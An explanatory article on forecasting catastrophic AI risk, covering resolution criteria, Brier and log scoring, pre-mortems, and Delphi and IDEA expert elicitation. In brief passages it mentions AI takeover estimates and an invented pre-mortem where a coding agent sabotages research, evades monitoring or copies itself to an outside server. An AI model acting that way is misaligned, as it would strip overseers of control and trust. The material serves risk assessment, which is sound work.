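# Structured forecasting of catastrophic risk in AI development

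## What it means to track a catastrophic risk estimate

Structured forecasting of catastrophic risk means using a set procedure to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a disaster, and revising that estimate as evidence comes in. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups all do some version of it. Their methods come partly from engineering, where analysts have long estimated how likely reactors and aircraft are to fail, and partly from tournaments in which people compete to predict political and economic events. To track a risk over time, forecasters need each year's estimate to measure the same thing, and they need some way to check it later.

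A forecast is a probability that someone assigns to a stated outcome occurring by a stated date. It comes with resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the outcome occurred. Resolution is the point at which the answer under those rules becomes known.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). That gives an outcome and a date, but no probability to track. One listener will take "high" to mean 10% and another 60%, and if Christiano calls the risk high again next year, nobody will know whether his estimate has changed. He then gave a number, saying that takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.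 *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported the first statement without the coin flip, so its readers did not see the number.

Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This description still lacks criteria for deciding whether a takeover has happened, including who would judge and on what evidence. For example, it is unclear whether it would count if AI systems ran most of the economy but governments could still switch them off with ruinous consequences, or if AI systems controlled one country.

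A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). His earlier 50% estimate covers three years and assumes full speed, while this one covers one year and allows for some slowing, so it would be a mistake to plot them as a fall from 50% to 10%. The two statements may well express the same belief. A constant risk of about 21% a year compounds to 50% over three years, and Christiano also told Patel that at full speed the one-year risk is "significantly more than" 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, then reported the 10% as a point estimate, although Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude and 5% or 20% would fit his words about as well.

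### When the fine print decides

Good resolution criteria can produce forecasts that look odd. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts questions about AI to a standing group of forecasters. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes it as solved. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland gave a 2% chance that this would happen by 2027, almost entirely because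 of the two-year wait.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Euronews ran the headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The 2027 question will still resolve as "no". The proof appeared as some 17 million lines of code with no accompanying paper, so the two-year wait had probably not even started. Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030, about double the panel's median, now depends largely on how fast the Clay Institute works. The institute took seven years after publication to recognise the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture.

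A forecasting question worded precisely enough to have a clear answer can fail to measure what people cared about. Loose wording is worse, because "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions", as Mayland warns.

### Probability, odds and base rates

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, and 1% is 1 to 99. Odds are awkward in conversation, but they show differences between small probabilities more clearly than percentage points do. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 50% to 59%, also an increase of nine percentage points, multiplies them by about 1.4.

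Most forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. The rate depends on which cases they count as comparable. Mathematicians have solved one Millennium Problem in the roughly 25 years since the prizes began, and a rate of one per 25 years implies about an 18% chance of another in any five-year stretch. Mayland rejected that count because the problems are much older than the prizes, about a century on average. Seven problems over a century make 700 problem-years with one solution, which implies only about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six will be solved within five years. Neither estimate includes the effect of AI, so forecasters still need to adjust from there.

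### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. Suppose ten out of 100 questions will turn out "yes". A forecaster who gives 10% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish those ten from the other ninety. Another forecaster gives 40% to the ten that happen and 20% to the ninety that don't. She is badly calibrated, since her 40% events always happen and her 20% events never do, but she has separated the two groups perfectly. Statisticians call this second skill discrimination.

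The Brier score rewards both. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the hundred questions above, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.09 and the poorly calibrated one 0.072. The 2025 paper *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* examined ten forecasters whom the forecasting platform Metaculus had hired for their track records. Their median Brier scores ranged from about 0.005 to 0.16, depending on the subject.

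The score also gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is q but announces p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic score shares this property. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better (some people reverse the sign).

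The two scoring rules can rank forecasters differently. In this invented example, forecasters A and B answer the same four questions about the coming year. Each cell gives the probability, then the squared error, then the natural-log penalty.

| Question | Happened? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a named coding test | Yes | 60%; 0.16; 0.51 | 95%; 0.0025; 0.05 |
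| A named law takes effect | No | 40%; 0.16; 0.51 | 5%; 0.0025; 0.05 |
| A company reports stolen model weights | No | 30%; 0.09; 0.36 | 5%; 0.0025; 0.05 |
| An AI agent shuts down a power station | Yes | 20%; 0.64; 1.61 | 1%; 0.98; 4.61 |
| Average | | Brier 0.26; log 0.75 | Brier 0.25; log 1.19 |

B wins narrowly on the Brier score and loses badly on the logarithmic one. The last row is responsible. A squared error can never exceed 1, so B's near-dismissal of the power station costs only about half as much again as A's 20%. The logarithmic penalty has no ceiling, and a forecaster who had said 0% would have received an infinite one. Had the power station stayed on, B would have won easily under both rules, so a single rare event settles the contest. (Somebody who shrugged and said 50% four times would have beaten A on both scores.)

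A 1% risk of catastrophe is a hundred times as large as a 0.01% risk. That difference matters a good deal, but it changes the Brier score on a single question by at most 0.02.

### Who makes the forecasts

A superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Philip Tetlock and collaborators first gave the name to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The company Good Judgment now certifies others from its own contests. A domain expert is someone chosen for knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes 60 superforecasters and more than 330 domain experts (computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy experts).

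Superforecasters have different habits from other forecasters. When asked what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027, Mayland started from the 0.27% share in late 2024, assumed it would double every year, and arrived at 2.2%. The median expert gave 7.3%. Mayland suspected that the experts were assuming progress in AI would translate directly into progress on the roads, and were giving too little weight to the limits imposed by regulation and manufacturing. Superforecasters also use finer gradations, often single percentage points, whereas typical forecasters round to the nearest ten and so cannot express a 3% risk.

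AI systems are becoming a third kind of forecaster. Several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus's contest, where people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a margin well within chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

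### What counts as a catastrophe

Even careful forecasts of catastrophe cannot be compared, because they define the word differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of the same panel in May and June 2026, used two thresholds of its own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts over several rounds, used a third. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing these risks, uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 to separate documents.

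| Source | What counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | Median expert: 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Median expert 62%, median superforecaster 70% |
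| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, with no new mitigations |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | None | None |

The first two rows come from one survey, and the expert figure falls from 62% to somewhere between 1% and 5% as the threshold rises from 50 people to 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million. When a threshold can be met by either deaths or financial losses, the losses can be much easier to reach. Victims of cybercrime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and at that rate the total would pass $100 billion in under five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that an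 authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. Christiano's takeover scenario doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows, since AI systems could in principle take control while leaving nearly everyone alive.

Forecasters who disagree sharply under one definition of catastrophe can be closer under another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics debated at length and ended about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. On a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, their medians were 40% and 30% respectively. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026)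 found that people with similar training, using the same data and definitions, still often reach very different conclusions about risk.

### The working cycle

Tracking a catastrophic risk estimate is a repeated process. Suppose a company fears that one of its AI agents could sabotage its research. The team imagines that this has already happened and writes down how. It turns the most plausible stories into questions with dates and resolution criteria, and asks experts and superforecasters for probabilities. Analysts break each story into steps (the agent gains access, evades monitoring, does lasting damage) and check whether the probabilities of the steps, multiplied together, match the probability people gave for the whole story. The team then chooses indicators, such as a test score or a count of monitoring failures, and writes down before seeing any results how much each would change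 the estimate. When the results arrive, the team updates the estimate as planned, and it periodically asks the same people the original questions again. As questions resolve, the team scores the answers and gives the better forecasters more weight in the next round. Scoring has the least data to work with so far. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the question about the catastrophe itself will hopefully only ever resolve as "no".

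## Pre-mortems, in which a team assumes its project has failed

A pre-mortem is a meeting early in a project at which the team assumes that the project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2007). Teams that track a risk can use it to collect stories of failure, which they later turn into questions about whether an event will happen by a given date. A pre-mortem doesn't produce probabilities, and some evidence suggests that people estimate them poorly just after writing such stories.

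### Klein's procedure

The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming impolitic. Then each person, starting with the project manager, reads out one new reason, and they keep taking turns until the lists run out. After the meeting the project manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

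In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and anyone who answers is casting doubt on a colleague's work. A pre-mortem begins with the announcement that the project has failed, so finding a cause is simply doing the task well. Klein describes a team building software for military planners. One member, who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on the laptops used in the field, so users who needed quick answers would wait hours. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

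Contractors at Savannah River, a US nuclear site, adopted the method soon after Klein's article appeared and added their own rules. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, describes these rules. The facilitator describes the failure vividly, with lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid eye contact in the street. Participants write in silence for up to 20 minutes, stopping earlier if fewer than a fifth of them are still writing. Teams can also invite a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project.

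### An invented model release

Suppose an AI company plans to release a coding agent that will work inside its customers' cloud accounts, and the leader of a twelve-person pre-mortem has to decide how to describe the failure. If she says only that the release failed, most answers will be about prices, bugs and competitors. If she says that the agent copied itself to an outside server, all the answers will be versions of that story. So she specifies how severe the failure was but not what caused it. She tells the team that it is 30 September 2027, six months after launch, and the company has withdrawn the agent because it played a part in an incident that did more than $1 billion in damage.

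After 15 minutes of silent writing, the monitoring engineer reads out that alerts arrived faster than people could review them, and nobody opened the one that mattered. An account manager says a large customer wanted the agent's permission limits lifted, and the company agreed in order to close the sale. A tester says the hacking evaluation gave the agent two hours per task, while real attackers gave it two weeks. Somebody blames a rival's launch for making everyone hurry. The team lists 31 reasons in all.

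To track any of these over time, the team needs an indicator and a question with a definite answer.

| Reason | Indicator | Forecasting question |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts outran the reviewers | Share of high-severity alerts that a person opens within an hour | Will the share fall below 90% in any week from 1 April to 30 September 2027, according to the monitoring log? |
| The company lifted limits for a big customer | Number of customers exempt from the permission limits | Will the security team's register show more than five exemptions on 30 June 2027? |
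| Testers gave the agent too little time | Gap between success rates in two-hour and two-week runs on the same hacking tasks | Will the gap be at least 20 percentage points in the test due by 31 May 2027? |

The alert question will resolve within six months, so the team can score people's answers to it, but it is only indirectly related to a billion-dollar incident. To connect the two, the team might add a conditional forecast: if the share falls below 90%, how likely is it that reviewers later find a harmful action whose alert sat unopened for more than a day? The indicator can also mislead, because hurried reviewers can keep the percentage high by opening alerts without reading them.

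The complaint about the rival is harder to use. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi and two colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting basketball and fantasy football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. The studies mainly compared people who imagined failure with people who imagined success. Those who imagined failure became less confident, but they blamed more of the outcome on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals working alone, and a team whose members know each other's jobs may accept fewer excuses. Even so, the leader in the invented example would do well to ask what the company itself did when the rival launched. If it cut tests short, the team can count how many tests are shortened.

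### What AI developers have published

There is little public record of real pre-mortems at AI developers, and the nearest documented exercises use parts of the method. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop in which groups of experts first worked out how people might misuse a proposed capability and then looked for fixes. The organisers found that groups discussed the vulnerabilities more candidly when they knew from the start that they would look for fixes afterwards. Klein's procedure might benefit from the same announcement, since its fixes come after the meeting, when the project manager reviews the list.

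For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers interviewed people who build AI agents and had each of them fill in a bow-tie diagram, with a risk in the middle, causes on the left and consequences on the right. Participants then added controls that could interrupt each path. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, includes the fishbone diagram, in which analysts start from an event such as a model producing toxic content and branch backwards to causes such as toxic training data. Both exercises reason backwards, as a pre-mortem does, but somebody must name the event first, so they suit dangers the team already knows about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses a more open-ended alternative from industrial safety called hazard identification, a structured brainstorm early in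 a project that covers hazards, the events that might set them off, and existing controls.

### What the experiments measured

Klein's article rests its case on a single finding from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who treated an event as certain came up with about 30% more reasons for it. (Certainty mattered more than whether the event lay in the past or the future.) The article says that prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already occurred, increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". As Collins points out in *The premortem*, this overstates the result, because the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of 10 and the extra three are trivial, its plan does not improve. The Savannah River guide cites the finding secondhand,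 as an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

Later experiments measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and had them assess it under one of five conditions, which included a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. Confidence also rose most in the pre-mortem condition once the students had thought of solutions. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small. A drop in confidence is an improvement only if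 people were too confident to begin with, and nobody could check whether the students in the 2010 experiment were, because the epidemic plan was never carried out.

The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016). They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams were trained in pre-mortems and the others in ordinary brainstorming. Every team got the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both.

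Collins reports that pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had spotted the surprises that occurred, and the pre-mortem teams did better there too. This check is unusually close to a test against reality, but it covers only one scenario, and 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams. Gallop's dissertation on the study, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that pre-mortems did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

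Working teams have identified many risks through pre-mortems. In the Savannah River review, 39 pre-mortems of about three hours each produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32. Of the 425 risks that ended up in project registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems, and a later review that went through each project activity by activity added the other 112. But the pre-mortems came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed, and there was no comparison group that started with another method. A good list of risks also doesn't guarantee a better plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that thought of 17.8 reasons for failure on average. These included that their games were too complex, but few of the teams then scaled back their designs.

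None of these studies tested whether people give better calibrated probabilities after a pre-mortem. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign forecasters to a pre-mortem or another exercise, collect probabilities on many questions, wait for the answers and compare Brier scores. Keysor and colleagues list forecasts among the subjects for future studies.

### How imagining a failure changes its probability

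A pre-mortem begins by setting the probability of failure to 100%. What people write afterwards bears on how likely each cause is given that the project failed. The probability that a project fails from a particular cause is

P(failure from cause C) = P(failure) × P(cause C, given failure)

and the exercise gives no information about the first factor. If five of the twelve people in the invented meeting mention unread alerts, this may suggest that alerts would be a common cause of failure. Whether failure has a 10% or a 0.1% chance is a separate question. People may nevertheless leave the room with a higher number in their heads.

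Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. The good-season group was more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Students who also explained the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. Carroll interpreted these results to mean that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

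Breaking an outcome into a list has a similar effect. In Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge it more probable. The theory gives each description a support value s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

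s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone's support for "the release causes a serious incident" is 1 and for "it doesn't" is 9, so she puts the risk at 10%. Then she reads a version of the first statement that lists theft of the model, sabotage by the agent, misuse by a customer, or any other cause. This brings more evidence to mind, so her support for it rises to 2 and her estimate to 2/11, or 18%, even though the release hasn't changed. A list of ways for the release to go well would lower her estimate in the same way. A pre-mortem that ends with 31 ways to fail and no ways to succeed is extremely one-sided, so it would tend to raise estimates.

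Asking people for a long list of reasons they might fail can also raise their confidence instead of lowering it. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, studied 227 psychology students around the time of an exam. Four weeks beforehand, students who listed three ways they might do badly rated their likelihood of success at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, against 8.2 for students who listed nothing. But a few minutes before the exam, students asked to list twelve ways they might do badly gave 8.0, against 7.0 for those who listed nothing. People asked for twelve thoughts managed only about ten, and the students apparently took the difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely. Confidence fell in the pre-mortem experiments, so this reversal probably isn't the usual result. Still, a team that struggles to think of more reasons for failure may wrongly take that as evidence that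 its plan is sound.

For an ordinary project, a push towards pessimism is often useful, because people habitually underestimate how long their work will take. Catastrophes have no comparable record to show whether the starting estimate was too low, and a pre-mortem that raises the estimate from 1% to 2% doubles the apparent risk without any new evidence.

Teams usually list causes of failure first and judge their likelihood later. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about pre-mortems for policy, have participants identify plausible reasons for the failure before assessing which are at all likely. The Uncertainty Project, which publishes guides to decision-making, makes estimating probabilities an optional later step and suggests using a short Delphi exercise, a kind of expert panel. Savannah River teams also grade their risks as high, moderate or low after listing them.

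A gap of an hour may not be enough. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites an experiment in which people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later. Explaining a second outcome may work better than waiting. In the paper's own three experiments, people who explained two different outcomes made less biased judgments than people who explained one, and the second outcome only had to be plausible, not the opposite of the first. For the coding agent, forecasters could write one account of the billion-dollar incident and another of a release with a few minor leaks and a busy support desk before giving a probability. Alternatively, the company could get its probabilities from people who weren't at the meeting.

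### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing division of labour of this kind. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts who rely on past losses can price only the first group, and tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible. Under the proposal, teams of writers would keep moving events from the third group into the second, and underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would put numbers on them.

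An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI. It sends the story to a community of underwriters, who estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it occurs. The underwriters also watch real events and revise their estimates. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts another.

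The mathematics comes from insurance. Catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, an invented scenario with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a loss of $500 billion adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, and one with a 1 in 50 chance and a loss of $10 billion adds $200 million. An analyst who counted only past events would have put both at zero. The sum is valid only if the scenarios don't overlap, and a team that writes many scenarios will eventually describe the same attack twice.

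The proposal is modelled on a real exercise in which the US terrorism insurance programme had insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Such precision helps insurers estimate damage because they can look up which buildings they cover downwind. But the insurers did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was, so the exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the proposal.

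The detail in a story makes its likelihood harder to judge. A bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour is almost impossible, so underwriters need to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. The vividness that makes a story useful for estimating damage may also make the event seem more likely, as it did for Carroll's students. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain excessive pessimism as well, because underwriters can give implausible stories a low weight. They also argue from their mathematical model that writers and underwriters should stay independent. Independence protects underwriters from the writers' enthusiasm, but not from the vividness of the story, which they still have to read. An agency could check for this effect by giving half of its underwriters the full story and the other half a one-line description of the general class of event.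 The full story describes a narrower event, so it should get a lower probability. If it gets a higher one, the storytelling has inflated the estimate.

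## Getting probabilities from groups of experts

A team with a list of possible failures still needs a probability for each. Relying on one expert is risky because nobody can tell in advance who will estimate well. Seniority is a poor guide, and according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, more confident people are no more accurate on average. Analysts therefore usually ask a group. In an ordinary meeting, though, people defer to senior colleagues and shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. To limit these effects, researchers have designed several versions of elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities from people and combining them.

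### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing, and each replies alone with an estimate and written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing or the group has completed the planned number of rounds.

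Suppose the company with the coding agent asks how likely a billion-dollar incident is within six months of launch. The chief scientist thinks 0.5% and the monitoring engineer thinks 8%. In a meeting, the engineer may keep quiet once the chief scientist has spoken. In a Delphi study, she has already written down her 8% and explained that nobody can read the alerts fast enough. The chief scientist has to consider that argument without knowing whose it is, and he can change his answer without publicly backing down.

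People may still drift towards the group's average because it is the average, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right. The method is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months. For a 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

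### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it as a modified Delphi with one open discussion between two rounds of private estimates.

| Step | What happens | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Experts research the question and answer it alone | Anchoring on other people's numbers |
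| Discuss | They see everyone's answers under code names and argue about evidence and wording | Misread questions, neglected counter-evidence |
| Estimate | They answer again in private | Pressure to agree with the group |
| Aggregate | An analyst combines the answers with a formula | Dominance by forceful members |

For a quantity, such as the number of serious incidents next year, each expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

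1. What is the lowest the value could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The limits come first because someone who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it. Thinking about both extremes also brings to mind evidence on each side, and the word "plausibly" discourages limits too wide to be useful. The last question lets people state their confidence in their range instead of having to give a range for a set level, such as 90%. In an earlier experiment, this reduced overconfidence.

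The analyst then rescales everyone's range to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new lower limit is

B − (B − L) × S/C

and the upper limit works the same way. An expert who guesses 10 incidents, with a range of 4 to 30 and 60% confidence, gets an 80% range of 2 to about 37. The formula is crude, since it assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence, but the expert sees the result and can correct it in the second round.

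When estimating the probability of a single event, experts answer only the first three questions, so they don't have to state how confident they are in their own degree of belief. Most questions about AI catastrophes take this form. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, acknowledge that a range around a one-off probability may have no clear meaning. Many researchers defend the range mainly as a way to improve the best guess.

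### Testing IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried the method on 14 questions about the reef's near future, covering topics such as water temperature and shark catches. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. Thirteen of the questions resolved within about six months.

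Hemming and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. In one group, everyone answered 0.5 or less except one person, whose answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The group's median was no higher than 0.5 both before and after the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest improvements on this question mostly to clearing up ambiguous wording, and one participant explained that a first answer of 60 had been a mistake for 0.6.

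Across all the questions, people who changed a best guess moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but the group averages moved closer only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion improved the groups' 80% ranges more. They contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Groups were already more accurate than the typical individual in the first round, so much of the benefit came from averaging alone. Groups of five to nine did about as well as all 58 people combined.

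Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants named men as experts more than twice as often as women, but men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women's. The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. The questions were about things that agencies measure regularly, so good results don't show that IDEA works for events without a record.

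### Cooke's classical model

IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

Her weight is then the product of two scores, calibration and information. The calibration score measures how well her stated chances fit the results. With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside her 5% to 95% range about twice. Her score is about 0.62 out of a maximum of 1 if this happens four times, twice on each side, and about 0.006 if it happens eight times, four on each side. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Information scores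 usually vary much less than calibration scores, so an expert can't make up for a poor record by giving narrow ranges.

Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions beats weighting them equally. Scoring both methods on the seed questions used to set the weights favours performance weighting. In 2008 the decision scientist Robert Clemen tested the weights on held-out seed questions and found no consistent advantage. Hanea and colleagues report that in later studies that also used held-out questions, the weighted panels were better calibrated and more accurate. The choice sometimes makes little difference. In a 2019 elicitation on melting ice sheets that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the weighted and unweighted medians for 2050 were close together under strong warming.

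The evidence for Cooke's weights comes from measurable quantities such as these. Hanea and colleagues explain that experts must answer many more seed questions about event probabilities than about quantities before their scores become stable. Suppose one expert gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and another gives 3%. Even if 3% is correct, there is about a 19% chance that at most one of the events happens, which would make the expert who said 1% look better. Hanea and colleagues therefore tried weights based on behaviour, such as the quality of people's reasons and their willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of these methods performed about equally well, and most beat the simple mean and median.

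### How the combining rule changes the answer

Three experts put the risk of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The mean of their estimates is 3.7% and the median is 1%. An analyst can also take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/9. The cube root of their product is about 1/96, which converts to a probability of about 1.03%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
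|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.22% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, and hardly changes when the least worried one lowers her forecast by a factor of 100. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest forecasts, and a single forecast of exactly 0% would make it zero. The median is not affected by how extreme those forecasts are. This is useful when an outlier has misread the question, as with the starfish, but harmful when the outlier is the only person who knows about a particular danger.

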